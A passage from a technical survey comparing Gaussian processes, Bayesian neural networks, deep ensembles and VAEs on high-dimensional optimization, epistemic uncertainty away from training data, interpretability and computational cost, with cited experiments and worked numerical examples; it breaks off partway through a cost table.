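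Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi tested this correction in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (2024). They gave a standard GP a prior that favours lengthscales proportional to $\sqrt d$, changed little else, and found that it matched or beat specialized methods on problems with up to thousands of inputs. Fotias and Gaganis used the default GP in the BoTorch library with a squared-exponential kernel, and recent versions of that default include such a prior. Hirt and colleagues describe their GP as the standard Matérn baseline and do not mention scaling its lengthscales. If they did not scale them, their comparison shows how a poorly scaled GP performs with a thousand inputs, and a corrected one might have done much better.

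Other comparisons do not test the surrogate separately from the rest of the method. In *Robust design optimization for a nonlinear system*, a method with a BNN found the best design in a ten-dimensional test problem and a GP-based method did not. But the BNN was one part of a system that also divided the design space into regions, resized them during the search and chose its own training points. The result supports the system as a whole but does not show how much the BNN contributed.

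### Experiments that would separate the explanations

None of these tests establishes whether learned features caused the better result. The clearest test would compare a finite BNN with its own infinite-width limit, using the same architecture, priors and data. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* recommends making this comparison routinely. If the finite network performs better with accurate sampling, learned features are the likely reason. Measuring how far its kernel has moved from the prior, as Aitchison did, would check that explanation. The comparison should also include a GP with fitted and properly scaled lengthscales, because otherwise the network could again do better only because the GP's kernel was poor.

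The learning rates could be tested directly on two sets of artificial functions, one made up of generalized additive models and the other without that structure. The theory predicts that the advantage of networks over GPs will grow with more data on the first set but not on the second. The effect may be hard to see. With ten inputs, a hundredfold increase in data reduces the error by a factor of 4.6 at the best possible rate and by 3.5 at the fastest rate the theorem allows for a GP, so the experiment would need a wide range of sample sizes and many repetitions. Running it with variational inference, dropout and ensembles as well as with long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains would show how much of the theoretical advantage remains with the approximations people use in practice.

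## Epistemic uncertainty away from the training data

Error bars are most valuable where data are missing, such as for untried designs in Bayesian optimization or a medical scan unlike any in the training data. Epistemic uncertainty should be large in these cases, but researchers disagree about how to judge an estimate of it. Some judge it by fidelity, or how closely it matches what the exact posterior would give, while others judge it by usefulness, or whether it is large for the unfamiliar inputs on which the model is wrong.

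These two standards can conflict. The exact posterior of the one-weight network $y=wx$ leaves no uncertainty at $x=0$, even if the true relation is $y=5+x$ and the prediction there is wrong by 5. A crude alarm based on distance to the nearest training input would flag $x=0$ if all the data lay near $x=1$. But it would also flag $x=3$, even if the true relation is $y=x$ and 99 measurements have reduced the exact variance there to 0.09.

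The argument for fidelity is that an exact posterior with the right prior and noise model can be trusted for every kind of input, whereas a score tuned to detect one kind of unfamiliar input may fail on the next. Those who favor usefulness argue that hardly anyone believes the default prior over a network's weights, so matching its posterior has little value for its own sake.

### A gap in the data

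A basic requirement is that uncertainty should rise where there are no data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They generated noisy points from a sine wave plus a random quadratic, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 but none between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted a Gaussian process (GP), a Bayesian neural network (BNN) sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and a network with Monte Carlo dropout to datasets of 15, 50 and 150 points.

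The GP and the BNN had narrow 95% intervals near the data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 made them wider overall, but still not noticeably wider in the gap than near the data.

A network with one hidden layer shows why. If unit $j$ has the output $h_j(x)$ and the outgoing weight $v_j$, dropout with probability $p$ gives the prediction a variance of

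$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=p(1-p)\sum_j v_j^2\,h_j(x)^2.$$

Nothing in this formula measures the distance from $x$ to the training data. With ReLU units, each $h_j(x)$ is zero up to some point and a straight line beyond it, or the reverse, so its square never curves downward, and neither does the sum. The variance between two points therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points, so it cannot bulge in the gap. Foong, Burt, Li and Turner proved in 2020 that dropout and mean-field variational inference have limitations of this kind in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Deeper networks, such as the dropout network of Djupskås and colleagues with its two hidden layers, can in principle avoid these limitations, but Foong and colleagues found that similar problems often persist in practice.

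The dropout results also depended on the random starting weights, with the mean squared error ranging from 0.14 to 0.33 across four runs. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled the predictions from several runs, the intervals did widen in the gap, because the predictions differed most there. The intervals were even closer in shape to the GP's when they trained the networks without dropout. Most of the improvement therefore came from using an ensemble, which requires training several networks.

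A test with two inputs had a similar result. The training points all lay outside a circle, and the true surface had ripples inside it. The GP's variance rose inside the circle, while the dropout variance stayed flat even though the errors there were large. These are toy problems with smooth functions, which suit a GP, and the dropout probability was always 0.15, but a reliable method should still succeed on them.

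Intervals that widen away from the training data may still be too narrow. Haußmann and colleagues fitted a curve with one input using a GP, a mean-field BNN, conformal prediction and a repulsive ensemble, whose training includes a term that pushes the members' predictions apart. Inside the training range, all four methods had close to the intended coverage. When the test included points outside the range, the coverage of all four clearly departed from the intended level. Outside the range, the width of the intervals depends on the kernel in a GP, and on the architecture, the prior and the approximation in a network, rather than on the data.

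### A turbulence model outside its training range

In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on an engineering problem whose answer they could calculate exactly. A turbulence closure estimates the effect of turbulent motion that a flow simulation does not resolve. Theirs is a known formula that calculates three coefficients from two inputs describing how the fluid stretches and rotates. They trained small networks of 963 weights each to imitate the formula, and used 40 networks in the deep ensemble.

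The training set had 80,000 points. Grogan and colleagues write that the exact GP had access to all the training data, but they do not separately state how many points it used. An approximate GP summarized the data with 1,000 representative inputs and used a different kernel, so comparing the two GPs does not isolate the effect of the approximation.

The formula takes a different form depending on the sign of a quantity $D$. After training on the full range, Grogan and colleagues retrained every method on only the inputs with $D\ge0$, and then on only those with $D\le0$. The table gives the root mean squared errors.

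| Method | Full range | Only $D\ge0$ | Only $D\le0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 0.0000214 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.000459 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.000845 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Variational BNN | 0.000876 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| Approximate GP | 0.00168 | 0.021 | 0.059 |

The exact GP was the most accurate in every case, but its advantage over the ensemble shrank from a factor of 21 to about 2 or less. The negative log-likelihood, which also accounts for the error bars, gives a different ranking. The next table shows its total over the test points, in millions (lower is better).

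| Method | Full range | Only $D\ge0$ | Only $D\le0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | −10.8 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Deep ensemble | −10.4 | −5.9 | −5.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −9.2 | 1,174 | 22,610 |
| Variational BNN | −8.4 | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| Approximate GP | −6.1 | −4.1 | 8.8 |

The ensemble had the best likelihood in both tests with missing data, and Grogan and colleagues conclude that it is the best method overall. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the likelihood totals appear to include the part of the input range covered by the training data as well as the missing part, and a method can gain a lot from narrow error bars where its predictions are accurate. In the missing region, Grogan and colleagues judged the ensemble overconfident when trained on $D\ge0$ and found the GPs' error bars more robust.

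The test with $D\le0$ gives better support for the ensemble. The largest errors were not at the points furthest from the training data. The other methods' uncertainty grew with distance, while the ensemble's followed the errors more closely. However, the ensemble's uncertainty was still too small just outside the training data. Distance from the data is therefore an imperfect guide to error, which may also be a weakness of networks designed to measure that distance.

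The paper gives an unusually low dropout rate of 0.1%, at which about 96% of passes through the 40 hidden units would switch none of them off. The dropout predictions therefore hardly vary, so large errors receive a huge penalty. The variational BNN's error moved from third best to worst between the two tests, and Grogan and colleagues suspect that its good result came from a lucky start. Repeated runs would show how stable the ranking is.

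### One mode or several

The usual explanation for the success of ensembles is that they reach several modes of the posterior, while most variational methods describe only one. Suppose the posterior has two equally probable modes. In a gap in the data, networks from one mode predict 1 and networks from the other predict −1, with a variance of 0.01 within each mode. The exact epistemic variance is 1.01. A Gaussian fitted to one mode gives 0.01, while an ensemble with one network at the centre of each mode gives 1. Near the data, where both modes make the same prediction, the exact variance is 0.01 and the ensemble gives 0. The ensemble therefore misses about 1% of the variance in the gap and all of it near the data, provided its members reach both modes. If each random start is equally likely to lead to either mode, an ensemble of five networks has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching only one.

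Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan provided the best-known evidence for this explanation in 2019. They measured how often two networks gave different labels to the same test images. Networks trained from different random starts disagreed much more than networks sampled from the neighbourhood of a single solution, even at similar accuracy. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg give the same explanation for the weakness of both dropout and variational inference on unfamiliar inputs.

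However, some of an ensemble's advantage comes from averaging rather than from modes. Averaging makes predictions less confident, which helps if the members are overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery showed in 2021 that the benefit can disappear when the members are already well calibrated. Suppose two models each receive an independent clue about a label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each clue is right 80% of the time. Each model is calibrated if it gives its answer a probability of 0.8. When they agree, the average is also 0.8, but they are right 94% of the time, so the ensemble is underconfident. A comparison between an ensemble and a variational BNN should therefore first correct the confidence of both on held-out data. This is likely to narrow the gap on familiar inputs, but it offers no guarantee for unfamiliar ones.

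Approximating a single mode of the posterior can also be enough. Haußmann and colleagues trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points, with a square removed from the middle of the training data, and tested them on new points from the complete crescents. The average calibration error over ten runs was 0.066 for a single network, 0.052 for an ensemble of ten, 0.041 for a repulsive ensemble, and 0.032 for both mean-field variational inference and HMC. Haußmann and colleagues warn that mean-field variational inference may not match HMC on posteriors with well-separated modes or strong correlations between the weights.

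Sheinkman and Wade had found that mean-field intervals covered a curve better than those from HMC, and they repeated the comparison outside the training range. They trained networks on 370 points from the middle of a curve's range and tested them on 130 points from the two ends. HMC with ReLU units usually made the more accurate predictions, but its intervals for the curve contained almost none of the test points. Mean-field inference with ReLU units had better coverage, although in some regions neither method's uncertainty grew as expected.

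Sheinkman and Wade then combined ten variational runs from different random starts. Weighting the runs equally improved the intervals, as did stacking, which chooses the weights that best predict left-out training points. A third scheme, which tends to favour a single run, captured almost none of the uncertainty. These results fit the explanation based on modes, but combining several HMC runs did not improve the uncertainty estimates. If the sampler failed to explore the posterior, as Sheinkman and Wade suspect, the experiment is evidence against short sampling runs but not against the exact posterior.

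*Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) measured usefulness more directly, using chemical data. It compared an ensemble of five networks with two variational BNNs, all trained to predict the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. The data covered 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide and 7,165 small organic molecules. One BNN used the mean-field approximation, and the other used a radial distribution, in which the sizes of the random changes to different weights are linked to each other.

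They checked how many of the most uncertain quarter of the predictions were also among the least accurate quarter. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Training data | Measure | Ensemble | Mean-field BNN | Radial BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, all training data | Mean absolute error, meV per atom | 6 | 21 | 21 |
| | Uncertain predictions that were inaccurate | 42% | 42% | 35% |
| Titanium dioxide, one fifth of the data | Mean absolute error, meV per atom | 35 | 54 | 77 |
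| | Uncertain predictions that were inaccurate | 55% | 55% | 38% |
| Organic molecules | Mean absolute error, meV per atom | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| | Uncertain predictions that were inaccurate | 53% | 35% | 33% |

The ensemble had the lowest mean error and the best likelihood on all three data sets. On titanium dioxide, it was no better than the mean-field BNN at identifying inaccurate predictions. It was clearly better at this on the organic molecules, although both BNNs made fewer very large errors there, with root mean squared errors of 13.3 and 13.0 compared with 15.2 for the ensemble.

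Calibration alone is not enough to judge uncertainty estimates. With one fifth of the titanium dioxide data, the radial BNN had the lowest calibration error, at 0.05 compared with 0.20 for the ensemble, but a much worse negative log-likelihood, at 58 compared with −3.3. Calibration error measures how often the intervals miss the true value but not how far, and a few of the radial BNN's errors were enormous compared with its stated uncertainty. Farris and colleagues chose the test examples from the same collections as the training data, so these results do not show which method would do best on a new type of material.

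### The exact posterior on shifted inputs

The large HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues (2021) remains an important reference because it came much closer to the exact posterior than earlier work on modern networks. It partly supports the use of deep ensembles as approximations to that posterior. Deep ensembles matched HMC's predictions more closely than mean-field variational inference did, and about as closely as a simple minibatch sampler did, but their predictive distributions still differed noticeably from HMC's.

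HMC's poor results on corrupted images are the study's most awkward finding for those who favour approximating the posterior closely. Later in 2021, Izmailov, Nicholson, Lotfi and Wilson traced much of this failure to directions in which the training inputs do not vary. For example, the corner pixels of handwritten digits are almost always black. The data then contain no information about the weights attached to those pixels, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay instead pushes these weights towards zero, so the network ignores the corners.

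Suppose that a two-class classifier has a single score, and that 100 pixels are black in every training image. Each of their weights has a posterior variance of 1, the same as under the prior. If noise raises all of these pixels to 0.3, the weights add a random amount to the score with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100\times0.3^2}=3.$$

Averaging over the random weights lowers the confidence for an original score of 3 from 0.95 to about 0.81. The predicted class stays the same in this linear model, and the lower confidence is a reasonable response to an unfamiliar input. In a deep network, the predicted class can change because the random weights also disturb the hidden features.

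A follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues improved results under many kinds of shift by using a prior that gives weights less variance along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. The original failure therefore came from the prior, not from accurate inference itself. But this only partly defends accurate inference, because someone who uses the default prior gets worse predictions from a more accurate approximation of the posterior, and may not notice until the inputs change.

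### Doubts about the epistemic part

Comparisons of epistemic uncertainty also depend on how one measures it. For classifiers, the standard measure is the mutual information between the label and the weights. Wimmer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this quantity does not behave as a measure of ignorance should. If someone knows nothing about a coin, so that every probability of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If they know that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, it is 1 bit, even though they have ruled out every probability of heads except 0 and 1.

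The measure can also give low values when models disagree. If one model gives two classes the probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and another gives them (0.4, 0.6), they predict different classes, but the mutual information is only 0.03 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg describe alternatives that compare the models in pairs. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs is more sensitive to disagreement, but it is unbounded, and a single model that gives some class a probability near zero can dominate it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical and bounded version, avoids this problem but is less sensitive. Gillis and Trappenberg do not claim that either is best for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

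The values for the two coins make sense as the information expected from one toss, which would remove all uncertainty about the coin with two identical sides but reveal little about the completely unknown coin. The measure is therefore sensible for choosing which example to label next. It is less suitable as a general measure of ignorance, and a different measure might rank the methods differently.

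A poor approximation to the posterior can also make epistemic uncertainty look aleatoric. In the experiment with two crescents, Haußmann and colleagues found that the mean-field BNN was uncertain inside the missing square, but much of this uncertainty was counted as aleatoric, even though more data from the square would have reduced it. HMC separated the two types more cleanly. The entropy formula counts the average entropy of the individual models' predictions as aleatoric, which is correct only if each model is well calibrated. A user who looked only at the epistemic part could miss the gap in the data.

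Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because they argue that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers care about. They define uncertainty as the loss a person expects when making the best available decision, and the value of more data as the expected reduction in that loss. They show that mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, although it can still help in choosing the data.

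Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argued in the same year that common definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. For the coin with two identical sides, epistemic uncertainty is as large as possible if it is defined as disagreement between plausible models, but small if it is defined as the amount of data needed to find the right one. Error bars can still be useful, since a user can test whether they identify errors, but a paper should state which decision its epistemic measure is supposed to support.

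In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2025), Andreas Kirsch found that the measured disagreement between ensemble members tended to fall as networks grew wider, even on unfamiliar inputs. Kirsch calls this problem epistemic uncertainty collapse and suggests that a large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones.

For example, suppose that 1,000 small networks make independent predictions with a variance of 1. As a single ensemble, they have an epistemic variance of 1. If we instead divide them into ten groups of 100 and treat each group's average as one model, the variance between the ten models is only about 0.01. The data and the networks are the same in both cases, so the drop does not reflect any learning. It occurs because the usual formula does not count disagreement within the groups. Kirsch found the same collapse when grouping real networks. Splitting large image classifiers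 into varied smaller models recovered some of the lost uncertainty, which supports this explanation.

A fall in disagreement could also mean that larger networks generalize better, so a small epistemic variance is not always a fault. But the exact posterior of a very wide network with the standard prior approaches a GP posterior, which keeps a large variance away from the data. An ensemble of large networks can therefore be less faithful to the exact posterior than an ensemble of small ones, even if its predictions are more accurate.

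### Choosing between encoders for new data

Epistemic uncertainty can also help decide which existing model to use when the data change. In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained 17 encoders on four collections of time series: sound recordings, human movement, machine torque and electrical transformer temperatures. Each encoder compresses a stretch of data into a code and has a probability distribution over its weights, so repeated draws of the weights give different codes for the same input. This variation comes from uncertainty about the model, unlike the spread of a variational autoencoder's codes.

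For a new data set, the system measures how much each encoder's codes vary and divides this by the same measure on the encoder's source data. A ratio $r$ above 1 means the encoder is more uncertain than usual. The system selects the encoders with the lowest ratios and weights them in proportion to $1/r$, so two encoders with ratios of 1 and 2 get weights of two thirds and one third. It can select encoders without labels, but the forecasting component still has to be trained on labelled examples of the new data.

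Toure and colleagues tested the system on seven new data sets, ranging from torque measured under different operating conditions to weather and electrical signals from muscles. They compared it with a method that selects encoders by the statistical similarity between the new and source data.

| Average over seven data sets | Selection by similarity | Selection by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.086 | 0.072 |
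| Negative log-likelihood | 0.907 | 0.836 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 82.3% | 89.0% |

Both methods forecast with similar accuracy, so the main benefit was better error bars. This improvement is evidence of usefulness under realistic changes in the data, and it did not require an exact posterior. However, the two methods selected different encoders and also weighted them differently, so the comparison does not show which difference improved the error bars. The low ratios helped to find a group of suitable encoders, but within that group the encoders that reconstructed the new data best did not always produce the best forecasts.

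### How to test fidelity against usefulness

Existing experiments cannot settle whether fidelity or usefulness is the better standard, because they change other things along with the quality of the inference. Ensembles and variational BNNs differ in their training as well as in their closeness to the posterior, and few studies have a reliable reference posterior to compare them with. A better experiment would use networks small enough that many long HMC runs from different starting points agree. For each approximate method, researchers would measure how far its predictions are from HMC's and how well its uncertainty identifies its errors.

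They should do this for several priors and move the test inputs away from the training data in small steps. Some of the true functions should be random draws from the prior. For these, the exact posterior has the best expected log-likelihood by definition, so if a method consistently beat HMC, the sampler would be at fault. Functions that the prior makes very improbable, or that the network cannot represent, are more informative. If methods closer to the exact posterior still identified errors better across most priors and kinds of shift, more accurate inference would be worth pursuing for its own sake. If they did no better, or did worse, researchers should instead work on priors and on direct tests of error detection.

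The experiment should also add training data in the unfamiliar region and repeat the measurements. A good epistemic estimate should fall there as the predictions improve. An estimate that stays high may reflect noise, and one that was low from the start failed to show that the model lacked data there.

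## Interpretability: what a person can read from each model

An error bar is more useful if someone can find out why it is wide. Researchers call a model interpretable in at least three senses, and a model can do well in one and badly in another. A person may be able to see the model's assumptions (for example, that the effect of a drug changes smoothly with the dose), the reasons for a prediction (such as which measurements made it high), or the reasons for the uncertainty (such as a lack of patients over 80 in the training data).

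Scheidegger calls Gaussian processes (GPs) the "most analytically transparent" way to attach uncertainty to a flexible regression. This is an opinion, but the formulas support it when there are few data. A user can read the model's assumptions from the kernel, list how much each measurement contributes to the predicted mean, and calculate how much another measurement would reduce the variance. With thousands of measurements and dozens of inputs, the list is too long to read, so users rely on summaries of the fitted kernel instead.

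### One lengthscale per input

The most common summary of a Gaussian process comes from automatic relevance determination (ARD), which gives the kernel a separate lengthscale for each input and fits them by maximizing the marginal likelihood. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026), a survey of the method, includes an example with 120 generated observations that depend on one input but not on a second. The fitted lengthscales were about 1.7 for the relevant input and 140 for the irrelevant one. Moving 3 units along the relevant input reduces the correlation between function values to 0.21, but the same move along the irrelevant one leaves it at 0.9998, so the fitted function is almost flat in that direction. Maximizing the marginal likelihood gives the irrelevant input a long lengthscale because a shorter one would make the model more flexible without improving the fit.

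Users rank the inputs by relevance, which is the inverse of each input's lengthscale. No input gets a relevance of exactly zero, so they have to choose a cutoff. One good way is to add an artificial input known to be irrelevant and keep only the real inputs that rank clearly above it.

However, a short lengthscale means that the function changes quickly along an input, not that the input matters much for prediction. *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (2015) pointed this out, and *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (Paananen, Piironen and colleagues, 2017) showed how misleading it can be to rank inputs by inverse lengthscale. Its test function was the sum of eight effects of equal variance, one per input, ranging from an almost straight line to a full sine wave. Averaged over 200 data sets, the relevance estimated from inverse lengthscales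 was close to zero for four of the inputs, although those four contributed half of the signal.

Paananen and colleagues proposed two alternatives based on predictions. One moves an input slightly and measures how much the predictive distribution changes. The other measures how much the predicted mean varies over the plausible values of an input. With normally distributed inputs, both rated all eight effects almost equally. With uniformly distributed inputs, they still favored the curved effects, though less than ARD did. This is expected for scores based on slopes, because over uniform inputs a full sine wave has an average squared slope of 9.9, compared with 3 for a straight line of equal variance. The average squared slope, which Cai presents as a remedy, therefore has a milder form of ARD's bias.

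Correlated inputs also make lengthscales harder to interpret. If two thermometers hang in the same room, a GP can predict equally well from either, so one of them may get a very long lengthscale even though temperature affects the output. A long lengthscale can therefore mean that an input is redundant rather than irrelevant. If the output depends only on the sum of two inputs, ARD marks both as relevant but does not show that only their sum matters.

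The lengthscales are also less certain than the predictions. Two fits with nearly identical predictions can have visibly different lengthscales, although Cai notes that the ranking is often more stable than the values. Adding inputs makes the ranking harder to use. One experiment had 150 observations, three relevant inputs and a growing number of irrelevant ones. With 40 inputs in total, the two strongest still stood out, but the weakest relevant input was almost indistinguishable from the irrelevant ones.

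### Splitting a function into trend, season and noise

A kernel can also describe the parts of a function. The sum of two independent GPs is a GP whose kernel is the sum of their kernels. If kernel $a$ describes a slow trend and kernel $b$ a yearly cycle, the posterior mean of the trend alone is

$$\bar f_a(x_*)=k_{a*}^\top\,(K_a+K_b+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y.$$

Suppose a single measurement is 4, and the prior variances are 2 for the trend, 1 for the season and 1 for the noise. The model attributes 2 to the trend, 1 to the season and 1 to noise. The posterior variance is 1 for the trend but 0.75 for the sum of trend and season, because the measurement constrains their sum more than how it is divided. Each part of such a plot therefore needs its own error bars, which also show whether a forecast's uncertainty comes mainly from the trend or the season.

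Multiplying two kernels makes points similar only if they are similar under both. For example, a periodic kernel times a squared-exponential kernel describes a cycle whose shape slowly changes. Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues (2013) automated the choice of kernel in *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search*. Their search starts with four simple types of kernel: squared exponential, periodic, linear and rational quadratic (a mixture of lengthscales). It fits each candidate and scores it by an approximation to the marginal likelihood. It then takes the best candidate, tries every way of adding a simple kernel, multiplying by one or replacing a part, and repeats.

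The search found a long-term trend, a yearly cycle and medium-term deviations in carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Rasmussen and Williams had chosen the same components by hand. The search also found that the yearly swings in monthly airline passenger numbers grew steadily larger.

In *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (2014), Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues generated a written report with figures for each data set. This works because every kernel can be rewritten as a sum of products, and each factor in a product changes the description in a consistent way (*Scaling up the Automatic Statistician*, 2017). Multiplying by a squared-exponential kernel, for instance, turns a global pattern into a local one.

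The available kernels and the noise in the data both limit what the descriptions can show. Solar irradiance hardly varied between 1645 and 1715, and no simple combination of kernels in the search could express this. The model still found the solar cycle, and its error bars widened quickly in the forecast, but a reader could not learn about the quiet period from its components. On artificial data with little noise, the search found all the relevant structure in all but one test, sometimes with an extra linear term. As the noise increased, it generally chose simpler kernels, so a missing component may only mean that the data were too noisy to reveal it.

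The method works best with one input, usually time. With several inputs, a GP can have a separate term for each input and each pair of inputs, and a user can plot each term. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 with 10 inputs to 4,950 with 100.

### What the numbers in a code mean

The prior of a variational autoencoder (VAE) is easy to state, but a reader can learn almost nothing about images from a standard Gaussian over codes. To inspect a VAE, a user usually runs a latent traversal, changing one number in the code, holding the others fixed and decoding the results. If only the width of a face changes, the user can label that number "width". A code is disentangled if each number controls one such property.

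Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unsupervised learning cannot guarantee disentanglement without further assumptions. The proof extends the earlier rotation argument to any prior with independent code numbers. It transforms each number to have a standard Gaussian distribution, rotates the code and reverses the first transformation. The new codes have the same prior as the old ones and, with a suitable decoder, give the same distribution of images, but every new number depends on all the old ones. Unlabelled data alone, however much there is, are therefore not enough to identify the disentangled codes.

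Real VAEs nevertheless often have readable codes, partly because the encoder has a separate Gaussian for each number in the code. Suppose that the exact posterior for a two-number code has variances of 0.2 and 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the two numbers correlated, and such an encoder cannot represent the correlation. Even with the best fit, the ELBO is 0.29 lower than for the unrotated code, so training pushes the model toward that one. Rolínek and colleagues described this effect in 2019. But it aligns the code with the directions that the image determines most and least precisely, which need not be the ones a doctor cares about. If the two variances are equal, rotation does not change the ELBO, so training does not push the code toward any particular directions.

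Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. They found that the random starting weights and the hyperparameters often affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels. A traversal that looks convincing in one training run may therefore not reappear in the next.

The identifiability result of Khemakhem and colleagues avoids the theorem's conclusion by using side information, such as which hospital each scan came from. Suppose brightness and shape are independent and Gaussian, and both have a variance of 1 in scans from one hospital. At a second hospital, brightness has a variance of 4 and shape still has a variance of 1. A 45-degree rotation leaves the codes independent at the first hospital but gives them a correlation of 0.6 at the second. If the model requires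 independence within each hospital, the data rule out the rotation. A person still has to work out what each code means, and the guarantee fails if brightness and shape are in fact correlated.

Even a perfectly disentangled code explains only how the decoder generates an image. If a separate classifier makes a diagnosis from the code, that diagnosis needs its own explanation.

### Are Bayesian networks easier to interpret?

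Sheinkman and Wade include a table that lists the interpretability of ordinary networks as "poor" and that of Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) as "improved". The table has no measurements to support these ratings, and their experiments on width, depth and shifted inputs measure accuracy, coverage and training time. Papamarkou and colleagues similarly claim that a posterior gives a probabilistic interpretation of a network's parameters, but they acknowledge that research is still needed to establish reproducible and interpretable inferences from deep networks.

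A reader can learn very little from the distribution of an individual weight. In tanh networks, this distribution can be centred on zero because of sign symmetry, even when the data determine the function well. A million such distributions are no easier to interpret than a million numbers, and the prior is also hard to interpret.

A posterior can also prevent a false explanation, which is a better argument for the claim. In the earlier example with two weights, the data determine only their sum. If the nine measurements average 1, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) fit equally well. A user who trained one network might conclude that the first input causes the output, or that the second does. The exact posterior gives each weight a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.73, which shows that the data don't determine the individual weights. An ensemble can show the same thing if its members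 rely on different inputs to make the same prediction.

This benefit depends on the approximation. Mean-field inference gives each weight the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.32, so a reader could wrongly conclude that both inputs probably contribute.

BNNs can also rank their inputs. ARD was first developed for BNNs by David MacKay, who gave the weights leaving each input a shared prior variance and fitted these variances to the data. Cai recounts that MacKay used ARD to win a 1993 energy-prediction competition with about 150 entrants. The win is evidence that his forecasts were accurate, but not that the rankings were right or that people understood them.

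### Finding the inputs that cause the doubt

Depeweg (2019), in *Modeling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with Bayesian Neural Networks and Latent Variables*, developed a way to explain the uncertainty itself. It splits the predictive standard deviation into an epistemic part $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ and an aleatoric part, then measures how strongly each responds to each input. For input $i$ and $N$ test points, the epistemic sensitivity is

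$$I_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\sigma_{\text{ep}}(x_n)}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right|.$$

A high aleatoric sensitivity suggests that the input interacts with an unmeasured variable, so it may be worth recording more variables. A high epistemic sensitivity is a reason to monitor the input, in case it moves outside the range of the training data.

In an artificial test with 500 points, one input determined the shape of a curve and had few large values, while another determined the noise level. The method correctly attributed epistemic uncertainty to the first input and aleatoric uncertainty to the second. On data from a ship's gas turbine, two of the 16 inputs, the temperature and pressure of the incoming air, had high epistemic sensitivity but little effect on the prediction. Each was constant throughout the data, so the network could not learn how changes in them affect the output.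 An engineer would want to know this before using the model in a different climate.

Depeweg concedes that such results cannot be evaluated directly on real data. The method also considers each input separately, and slopes can miss the cause of the uncertainty. For the earlier GP with one measurement at $x=0$, the slope of the standard deviation is 0.41 at $x=1$ but only 0.0003 at $x=3$, where the uncertainty is greater. The uncertainty has levelled off there, so the sensitivity is almost zero even though the uncertainty is due entirely to distance from the data.

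Counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations (CLUE), which Antorán and colleagues introduced in 2021, look further than the local slope. The method asks how an input would have to change for the model to become confident. It uses a VAE with decoder $g$ to search for a code that minimizes

$$H\big[p(y\mid g(z))\big]+\lambda\,d\big(g(z),x_0\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction, $x_0$ is the original input, $d$ measures distance and $\lambda$ sets how much distance matters. For a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the search might close the gap at the top, and the changed pixels show what caused the doubt. Searching over codes instead of pixels keeps the result looking like a real digit.

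The explanation depends on the VAE as well as the classifier. If $x_0$ is unlike the training data, the decoder may be unable to reproduce it, and some of the changes will then reflect the decoder's limits. There may also be several good explanations. For example, opening the gap further would make the same digit a clear 4.

Antorán and colleagues also ran a small user study. Participants saw examples of inputs on which the network was uncertain or confident, then predicted whether it would be uncertain about new ones. They did better with examples from CLUE than with examples from a sensitivity analysis like Depeweg's. This is a good test because it measures whether people can anticipate the model's uncertainty, but it does not show that they make better decisions. There is little measured evidence on either question. A fair comparison of the families would give people the same task with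 a GP, a BNN and an ensemble, and record how often they correctly overrule each model.

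## Computational cost of training, storage and prediction

A Gaussian process (GP) is easiest to interpret and needs the least computation when the dataset is small. As the dataset grows, an exact GP soon needs far more computation than a neural network. Some of the network methods multiply the computation needed for training, while others multiply the computation needed for every prediction.

In the table, $n$ is the number of training examples, $W$ is the number of weights in one network, and $S$ is the number of samples used for each prediction. A pass is one run of the network on one input.

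| Method | Training | Storage | One prediction with its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | About $n^3$ operations per hyperparameter setting | About $n^2$ numbers | About $n^2$ operations |
| GP with $m$ inducing points | About $nm^2$ operations per setting | About $m^2$ numbers | About $m^2$ operations |
| Bayesian neural network (BNN), mean-field | One training, often a slow one | $2W$ | $S$ passes |
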